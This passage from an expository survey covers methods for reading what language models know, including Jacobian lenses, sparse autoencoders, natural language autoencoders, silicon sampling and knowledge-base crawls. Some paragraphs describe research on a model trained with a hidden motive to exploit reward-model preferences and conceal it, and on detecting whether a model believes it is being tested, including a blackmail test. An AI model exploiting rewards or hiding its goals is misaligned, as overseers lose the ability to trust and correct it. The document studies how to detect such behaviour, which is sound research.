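To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can change it and watch the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. (Murphy and Brostow compared similar directions across models.) If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the calculation uses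 this average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation most inclines the model to write. Gurnee and colleagues call this technique the Jacobian lens. Each token has a corresponding direction at layer $\ell$, and typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. They call the set of activations that combinations of so few directions can produce the J-space.

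One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then applied the same test to probes. For each unstated middle step, such as "spider", they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average across all the middle steps. They split each probe into the part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also held the concept's J-space part fixed. A probe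 can therefore correctly identify what an activation contains while mostly reflecting information that has little effect on the answer.

The lens misses much of what the model knows. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions that required it to produce the answer. The model could evidently still use much of its knowledge without the part of the activations that the lens reads.

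Each direction also stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" records three concepts but doesn't show how they are related, and Chalmers's log would need to contain propositions.

### Sparse autoencoders

The lens is limited to the model's vocabulary, and a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the concepts in a network without either restriction. Like an ordinary autoencoder, it rebuilds its input from a code, but the input is an activation and the code is usually longer than the input. The restriction is that nearly all the numbers in the code must be zero. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the loss for an activation $x$ as:

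$$\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda R(z), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $D$. Each row of $D$ is a direction called a feature, and the code $z$ gives how much of each feature to add. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises codes that use many features. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

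Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a dictionary of features had "French" at (1, 0) and "law" at (0, 1). The code for an activation of (2, 1) would be two parts French and one part law. A larger dictionary might also have a feature for French law, in the direction (2, 1). That feature could rebuild the activation alone, so the sparsity penalty would favour it. Both descriptions are exact, but the concepts the model appears to have depend on the size of the dictionary.

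A sparse autoencoder reconstructs one activation from one text at a time, with an error we can measure. Even if it did this perfectly on a million texts, we would learn nothing about knowledge that those texts never activated.

The scores have also been far from perfect. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI thought that mapping all the concepts in such a model might take billions or trillions of features. Many of the features had no clear pattern, and OpenAI had no good way to check the interpretations of the rest.

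The dictionary also depends on the texts used to train it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents in which reward models, which score an assistant's replies during training, have 52 unusual preferences, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

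Earlier researchers had found that an AI agent could discover the motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder on general text. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model, even though the language model represented that idea. The autoencoder didn't reliably help the agents.

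### Curves that single features miss

Sparse autoencoders describe activations with straight directions, but models seem to arrange some concepts along curves. Bhalla and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B many sentences that differed only in the day, the temperature, the colour or a person's age. The activations for days of the week formed a loop, and those for colours formed a bowl-like surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's token probabilities smoothly, so the shape affects what the model writes.

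A small group of features could capture a whole curve by acting as its coordinates. In tests on artificial data containing known shapes, this worked best when about four features were active at a time. With fewer, the autoencoder broke the shapes into unrelated pieces, and with more, it spread each shape over many overlapping features. In real models, the researchers mostly found shapes spread over overlapping features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the company's account of the same work, gives temperature as an example. One feature is labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and another, at the opposite end of the curve, is about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but reading them one at a time won't show that the model arranges temperatures on a single scale.

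This may also explain why two training runs on the same model often produce different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The method found shapes they had not been looking for. They consider it unreliable because many features respond to several things at once, but they know of no better option.

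### Activations in sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into its input. It answers in sentences, which can express propositions that a list of features cannot. Training one requires activations whose contents researchers already know, and the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a model's answer to a query about electronic locks, made up a reason about memorable brand names.

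The natural language autoencoder, their main method, needs no questions. Its code is a piece of text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{E\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

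Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect.

The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. To get it started, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to use them. This raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer generates its descriptions at temperature 1, so each description is again a single sample from a language model.

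These descriptions have helped uncover faulty training data and a model's hidden motive. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and they later found examples with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. The method also helped AI agents find the hidden motive of the altered Haiku 3.5 without access to its training data. The results depended on the layer, though, and at a later one the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the idea behind them.

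Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to check whether Opus 4.6 believed a conversation was a test. Nobody can observe this belief directly, so they changed things that should affect it. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, references to testing in the descriptions became rarer, or at least no more common. Changing the activations to strengthen or weaken the idea of a test also had the expected effect. But in a test involving blackmail, the descriptions did not include suspicions that the model had written down, apparently because the researchers examined only 50 tokens of each reply. They consider the method suitable for comparing tests, but not for measuring how strongly the model believes something.

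### Are the sentences true?

The training rewards good reconstructions but doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

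They also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

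Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for judging a single claim. These results all concern claims about the input text, which a person can check by reading it, unlike claims about what the model is thinking.

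*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also describes a direct test of whether good reconstruction leads to true descriptions. Its authors trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's sincere guesses, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model judged the claims in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts:

| | Sincere guesses | False guesses |
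|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. Reinforcement learning also made the first system's descriptions less accurate. One likely reason for the similar scores is that both systems usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and that token carries much of the information needed for the reconstruction. A third system, trained only on the paragraph about the last token, scored 0.67.

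The experiment used a small, fairly old model and limited training data, so it doesn't show that the descriptions of larger models are this bad. The Opus 4.6 version was far more accurate, yet its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. So neither a high nor a low score reliably indicates whether a description is true. Readers can't judge this from the prose either, because false details are as fluent as true ones, as they are in text autoencoders that rebuild documents.

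### Why one activation is not an inventory

Suppose an observer wants to list everything a model knows about the rivers of France. No single activation contains all of that knowledge. A sentence about the Loire will activate some knowledge about the Loire, but probably none about where the Dordogne rises. Asking ten questions about each of 200 rivers takes 2,000 inputs, and comparing every pair of rivers on just one point takes another 19,900. The observer also has to know the rivers' names and think of the questions.

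Clock arithmetic is much easier to study completely than questions about France, which nobody can list in full. A 12-hour dial has only 144 possible sums, so a researcher can record the activations for all of them.

What a method finds also depends on what the model is asked to do. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. When they instead asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. Someone who examined only the first case might have concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length.

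A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can list millions of features without showing how the model combines them. A model that wrongly identified Lyon as the capital of France could still have features for Lyon, Paris, France and capital cities. To find the mistake, someone would have to give the model a sentence about the capital and see how it combined those features.

Even then, the context may have produced the mistake, as when a model gives the wrong boiling point while continuing a bad school essay. In Chalmers's terms, the observer would have found a proposition without knowing the model's attitude to it. Testing the model on the same subject in an encyclopedia article and with a direct question would help show whether it treats the statement as true or only predicts that a particular writer would make it.

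An observer who can't think of enough questions could sample them from the model, for example 1,000 questions about French rivers, and read the activations for each. This brings back the problem of unseen samples, because the observer would miss any river that none of the questions mention, even if the model contains a lot of information about it.

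## Can a model describe a distribution that it cannot sample from?

An observer can also question the model instead of reading its activations. To find out what percentage of Americans hold each view on immigration, for example, the observer could have the model answer as one American after another and count the answers, or could ask it once for the percentages. The two methods can give very different results, and asking for the percentages directly is often more accurate.

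### Silicon sampling

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) called the first method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They took real participants in American surveys and wrote a first-person backstory for each one, with details such as race, gender, age and party. GPT-3 then continued the backstory with an answer to a survey question. This gave them one simulated respondent for each real one, and they compared the two groups.

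The overall result is an average over prompts, so it depends on how common each backstory is. Argyle and colleagues took these proportions from a representative survey, because people who write on the internet don't represent the public as a whole. Suppose a model gives a candidate 80% of the vote among city backstories and 30% among rural ones. If three-quarters of the model's training text came from cities, its own mix of backstories would give the candidate 67.5%. In a country where half the voters live in cities, the right figure is 55%.

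The method assumes that each reply is a random draw from the answers that people with that backstory would give. Argyle and colleagues expected the totals to match in a large enough sample, even if a simulated person didn't match the real one. In their study of voting, they read the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the candidates' names instead of drawing answers. Elsewhere they drew answers at temperature 0.7, which raises a 60% probability to 64% when there are two options.

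GPT-3 was a base model, but a researcher who repeats the procedure with a chat assistant is using a post-trained one. Later evidence is mixed, according to a review of 25 studies cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The researcher also has to choose the model, temperature, amount of demographic detail and answer format. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how such choices affect the match with human data.

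### Random numbers from GPT-4o

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the assumption on much simpler tasks. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of its replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97%.

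GPT-4o did no better when the prompt stated the distribution. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, all 200 replies were A. When the researchers swapped the percentages, all 200 were B. They also asked for 1 and 5 equally often, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided 2, 3 and 4 as asked, but it also never wrote 5.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. In the 70/30 task, the raw score for A was 14.75 higher than the score for B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely at temperature 1. Sampling divides this difference by the temperature. A 70/30 split needs a difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

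The researchers also gave GPT-4o a procedure to follow. In the 70/30 task, it had to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied the rule correctly every time, but all its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. 200 uniformly random numbers would all be below 0.7 about once in $10^{31}$ attempts. In two of the other tasks, GPT-4o usually gave an answer that didn't follow from the number it had written.

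### Before and after post-training

The sampling program supplies the randomness, so a language model only needs to supply the right probabilities. Post-training seems to distort them. Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their post-trained versions on five tasks with a stated distribution, such as a fair coin. They measured the total variation distance between the distribution of 200 replies and the target. Even perfect draws would have an average distance of about 0.04, because 200 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 100 heads.

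| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did not sample well either. In an exception to the overall pattern, the post-trained Llama model was nearly perfect on a 70/30 split (0.02), while its base model was worse (0.15).

The comparison has a weakness, because the prompts included three worked examples for the base models and none for the post-trained models. To address this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They calculated how much post-training had changed each weight, then added different proportions of that change to the base model. For Qwen, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it.

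OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, and the distortion grew at every stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the ones before it, so these figures don't show what each would do alone.

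More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

### One question instead of a hundred personas

Jang and colleagues then used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, each with five possible answers. In the silicon-sampling version, GPT-4o answered every question as 100 different personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, they asked it once per question what percentage of the public would choose each answer. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the personas' answers and 0.22 for the percentages GPT-4o gave directly.

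An invented question with the same two distances shows what they mean:

| Answer | Real survey | Personas | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| Agree | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| Neither | 30% | 76% | 42% |
| Disagree | 25% | 12% | 22% |
| Strongly disagree | 15% | 0% | 3% |

For the personas, the total variation distance is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.08 + 0.46 + 0.13 + 0.15) = 0.46$$

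This means 46% of the simulated people would have to change their answers to match the survey. For the description, the differences are 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.12, which give a distance of 0.22. Chance explains little of the personas' error, since 100 random draws from the survey's distribution would have an average distance of about 0.08.

The personas did badly partly because each one's answers hardly varied. The researchers repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and 57 of them gave the same answer every time. People who share the same six characteristics still disagree with one another, even though each person might be just as consistent as a persona. If 60% of every group agrees with a statement and each persona gives its group's most common answer, the simulated survey will show 100% agreement. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each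 question didn't help, and the distance was 0.48.

Some uses require a separate answer from each simulated person. For these, Jang and colleagues kept the personas but varied the rest of the prompt at random. They used four orders for the answer options, three wordings of the question and three positions for the persona's description, for a total of 36 combinations. This reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra queries. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening phrase had little effect.

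Almost any added variety would bring such uniform answers closer to a real survey, so the researchers checked whether it had a realistic pattern. They compared the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans with the real gap on 25 questions. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so the new variety was at least partly realistic. But it comes from reordering the options or rewording the question, not from the differences in views that make real people with the same description disagree. Jang and colleagues don't know why these changes affect the answers.

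### Does the model know the distribution?

Jang and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves a model's knowledge of a distribution intact and damages only its ability to sample from it. Their simple tasks are weak evidence for this because the prompt had just stated the target distribution. GPT-4o's descriptions had an average distance of only about 0.03 from the target, but copying a figure such as "70%" from the prompt requires very little knowledge.

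GPT-4o could also write a list of 20 outcomes in nearly the right proportions. The lists were in almost the same order every time, so it was arranging outcomes to fit the percentages rather than drawing them independently. When the researchers asked for a list of just one outcome, its answers over repeated requests missed the percentages as badly as before.

The Pew questions are a better test, because those prompts didn't include the answer. However, the questions came from a collection published in 2023, a year before GPT-4o's release, so the results may have been in its training data. A model that has memorised a published table can report its contents, but it may be unable to estimate the answers to a new question. Researchers could test this with surveys published after the model's training. They could also check how well a single fixed distribution does on every question, since a model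 could get a fairly low distance by always predicting that most people would answer near the middle.

The results suggest that the personas failed for some reason other than a lack of knowledge. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the personas were further from the survey than the descriptions were (0.49 against 0.34). Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods were almost uncorrelated.

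An earlier study, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), combined questions from existing surveys with 346 people's new ratings of how likely they were to read various books, which the models could not have memorised. It compared three ways of getting a group's answers from a model. GPT-4's average distance from the human answers was 0.550 when measured from its token probabilities, 0.278 when it was asked for a string of 30 simulated answers, and 0.229 when it was asked for percentages. Its token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.363.

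Meister and colleagues call the difference between the second and third methods the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The distance was larger for strings than for percentages, by 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Some of this gap arises because the strings are short, since even 30 perfect draws would have an average distance of 0.115.

GPT-4's percentages had an average distance of 0.204 across the book ratings and American opinion questions, compared with 0.250 for people who tried the same task. In some trials, the model or person also saw the real results for five similar questions, which made the task easier. Meister and colleagues don't find the result encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing the views of their political opponents. The average doesn't show how well GPT-4 did on the books alone.

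Models newer than GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, vary widely. When Jang and colleagues repeated the simple tasks on five other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its replies, and it produced 59 different numbers, whereas 200 truly random draws would produce about 87. Across the five models and five tasks, ordinary sampling was more than 0.20 from the target in 21 of 25 cases, while lists of 20 were never more than 0.05 from it.

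Tests of these models' successors also stated the target in the prompt. Jang and colleagues repeated the survey comparison on only three small open models, where the descriptions again did better than the personas. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) provides some survey evidence from a newer model, GPT-5.4, by comparing a fast and a slow way of creating simulated respondents. The fast way was at least as good, but both differed meaningfully from human samples.

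### A preference for familiar text

Post-training also makes models less varied in ordinary writing, which researchers call mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to the people who rate replies. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward $r$ for a reply $y$ will depend on how typical it is as well as how good it is:

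$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives the reply, used as a measure of how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. (The full version also has a noise term.) A common form of post-training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Substituting the reward gives:

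$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. The other factors give the power distribution, which is the base model's distribution sharpened with an exponent of $1+\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the exponent is 4, the value that Karan and Du used to deliberately sharpen models' answers.

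Zhang and colleagues tested this with 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The reply that a base model found more probable tended to get a higher score for helpfulness, and they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This supports the idea that raters prefer typical text. But they measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so the estimates can't be used in it directly.

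Raters' preferences can't be the only cause, because OLMo 2 became a worse sampler when it was trained on example replies, before any training on preferences. Also, if post-training gave models a general preference for typical text, we might expect them to favour it when judging other writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely shifts its judgements towards predictable writing.

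Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask a model for several replies at once, each with a probability. In creative writing, this made the replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When they used an ordinary prompt to ask models to name an American state, the replies were mostly a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked for several replies with probabilities instead, the probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a public collection of training text. That collection is only a stand-in for Claude's real training data, so the match doesn't show that Claude can report what was in that data.

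The stated probabilities may not be why the method helps. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers in one list.

### Similar answers from different models

Combining replies from several models could make up for the lack of variety in one model's replies, but only if the models differ from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They used an embedding model to score the similarity of replies, with 1 for identical texts. Within a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

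These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good replies would normally be. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but replies to the same request share a subject and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't fully explain their similarity. A comparison with human replies to the same requests is still missing.

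Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so new training isn't the only possible remedy.

Models can each be repetitive without agreeing with one another. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models about flights, restaurants and products. Each model quickly settled on its own most common choices, but these choices overlapped little between models. The random-number test gave a similar result, as six models' most frequent answers were 42, 73, 47, 53 and 1. Combining models would add variety in cases like these, but the percentages would depend on which models the researcher included.

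### Predicting its own replies

A model can correctly describe the distribution of people's opinions even when its own answers don't match that distribution. Suppose GPT-4o correctly reports that 60% of Americans agree with a statement. If someone asks for its own opinion, it might agree every time. Its report is evidence that it can describe Americans' opinions, but a user who wants to know what it will write needs a description of the model's own answers.

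In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the reply it would write, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. They then ran the prompt separately to check. Before special training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

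Binder and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from general patterns in the examples, which another model could learn just as well. They trained GPT-4o to predict a version of Llama 3.1 70B, using the same number and mix of examples that Llama had received about itself. Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that isn't in the examples, though these models are now old.

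The model may work out its reply internally and then report the property. That would be a real ability, but a user could get the same information more reliably by running the prompt. A harder test would be to ask GPT-4o how often it would pick 42 if someone asked it for a random number 200 times, and compare its answer with the measured 78%.

A model given accurate information about its own habits may still not change them. In one test, Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with how often it had given each answer and asked it to correct the imbalance. The average distance from the target fell only from 0.52 to 0.47.

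Binder and colleagues' models also failed to predict properties of long replies, such as stories. A reliable self-description would be most useful for long replies, because they take much more work to read and compare than one-word answers, which a user can easily sample and count by the hundreds.

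## What do language models know about human society?

People who question a language model about society mostly want to learn about the society, and care about the model only as a source. Whether its answers are right depends on the world outside it, so a researcher has to compare them with records, surveys or experiments. The right comparison varies with the kind of knowledge. For a country with a tax on carbon emissions, at least four kinds are worth separating:

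| Kind of knowledge | Example | What a correct description contains | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about institutions and people | The tax began in 2019 | True statements, with few omissions | Laws, records and reference works |
| Distributions of opinion | 55% of adults support the tax | The share giving each answer, for a stated population and date | A representative survey |
| Effects of interventions | A leaflet raises support by 2 points | The direction and size of the change, and who changes | An experiment that assigns people at random |
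| Relations among attitudes | Supporters of the tax tend to support wind farms | How answers to different questions vary together | A survey that puts both questions to the same people |

A model can do well on one row and badly on another. For example, it might give the correct level of support for the tax but wrongly predict that a leaflet would raise that support by ten points.

### Crawling a model for facts

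Researchers usually test a model's factual knowledge with a fixed list of questions, which covers only the topics they thought to include. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They tried to avoid it by having GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, supply the topics as well as the facts. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, stores each statement as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize).

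The program started with one name, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined something like hyperlinks in 1945. It asked the model for triples about him. Some of these ended in another named entity, such as the university MIT. The program then asked for triples about each new entity, and so on, finishing one layer of names before starting the next. It reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Early crawls had moved on to translations and vocabulary, so Hu and colleagues had the model pick out the named entities and ignored everything else.

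The researchers stopped the crawl at the tenth layer. By then the program had queried the model on 5.8 million names and received a non-empty answer for 2.9 million of them. The database had 101 million triples. The crawl took 27 hours, and the whole project cost $3,500 in OpenAI fees.

To estimate how much of it was true, they drew 1,000 triples and searched the web for each one. A second model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each triple with the top five results and classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. "Plausible" covers statements that the search results neither clearly confirmed nor contradicted, so the share of true statements could be anywhere from about a third to about nine-tenths. A larger share of the entities, 74%, could be verified on the web. This share fell with distance from Bush and levelled off at about 70%. Some of the unverifiable entities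 were invented in series, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" followed by "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

Larger models were more accurate. On a sample of about 20,000 entities, web searches confirmed 78% of GPT-4o's triples, compared with 38% of the triples from the first five layers of GPT-4o-mini's crawl. Hu and colleagues estimated that a full crawl of GPT-4o would cost $825,000, which they couldn't afford.

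They also repeated the question about Bush 100 times. In 52 runs the model gave about 21 triples, and in another 32 it gave about 38. The 52 shorter runs contained 1,116 triples but only 79 different ones, so a typical run included about a quarter of the 79. Some of the 79 were paraphrases of each other, so the real coverage was higher. Even so, they asked about each name only once in the crawl, and asking again would probably have added statements.

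The database is also inconsistent. The river Elbe appears under several names, and its length is given as 1,094 km in three places and 1,091 km in two. Of 318,000 statements that one person is married to another, only 8,000 have a matching statement in the other direction.

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with the larger GPT-4.1 and got 100 million triples for $14,000. According to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), these cover 6.1 million entities. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) has only 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, but its program checks during the crawl whether two names refer to the same thing. A smaller database may therefore be better, and the number of triples is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

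Some researchers call the goal of this work an "epistemic twin", a comprehensive symbolic approximation of a model's knowledge. That is close to an ideal picture of what the model knows, so the crawl's omissions matter.

### What the crawl can't reach

Hu and colleagues consider their starting point unimportant, because general knowledge is so densely linked that any well-known entity leads to the others. This is probably right for famous people and places. But the crawl stopped after ten layers with names still left to explore, a limit that *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes as artificial, and the starting point determines which obscure entities lie within ten steps.

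A name also enters the database only if the model mentions it when asked about something else. If a model can answer questions about a village's mayor but never mentions her when asked about the village or anything else, the crawl will miss her, however many layers it has. The marriage statements suggest that such one-way links are common.

The restriction to named entities excludes much social knowledge. "Guests in this region take off their shoes" has no obvious entity as its subject, and neither do most statements about customs, manners and unwritten rules. A database could list every ministry in a country without recording whether people expect to bribe the officials.

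The wording of the request probably limited the answers too. Hu and colleagues found that the model gave a similar number of triples for every subject unless they told it to give more for better-known ones. In the finished database, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50. These round numbers suggest that many answers ended where the instructions implied they should, even though the model could have continued.

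For reasons like these, Hu and colleagues treat their method's output as a lower bound on what a model knows. Only the true statements count towards that bound. At least 7% of the checked statements were false, so the total of 101 million isn't a lower bound on what the model knows about the world.

### Opinions and the letter A

People in a population answer the same survey question differently, so a model has to reproduce the proportion who give each answer. In silicon sampling, researchers use a model to simulate a respondent for each person, and a small bias in how it answers multiple-choice questions can distort every proportion.

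In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to many models. All the models tended to choose the option labelled A, regardless of its content. This tendency was strongest in models with a few billion weights or fewer, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. People also favour certain positions in a list, but the models favoured the letter A even when it was not listed first.

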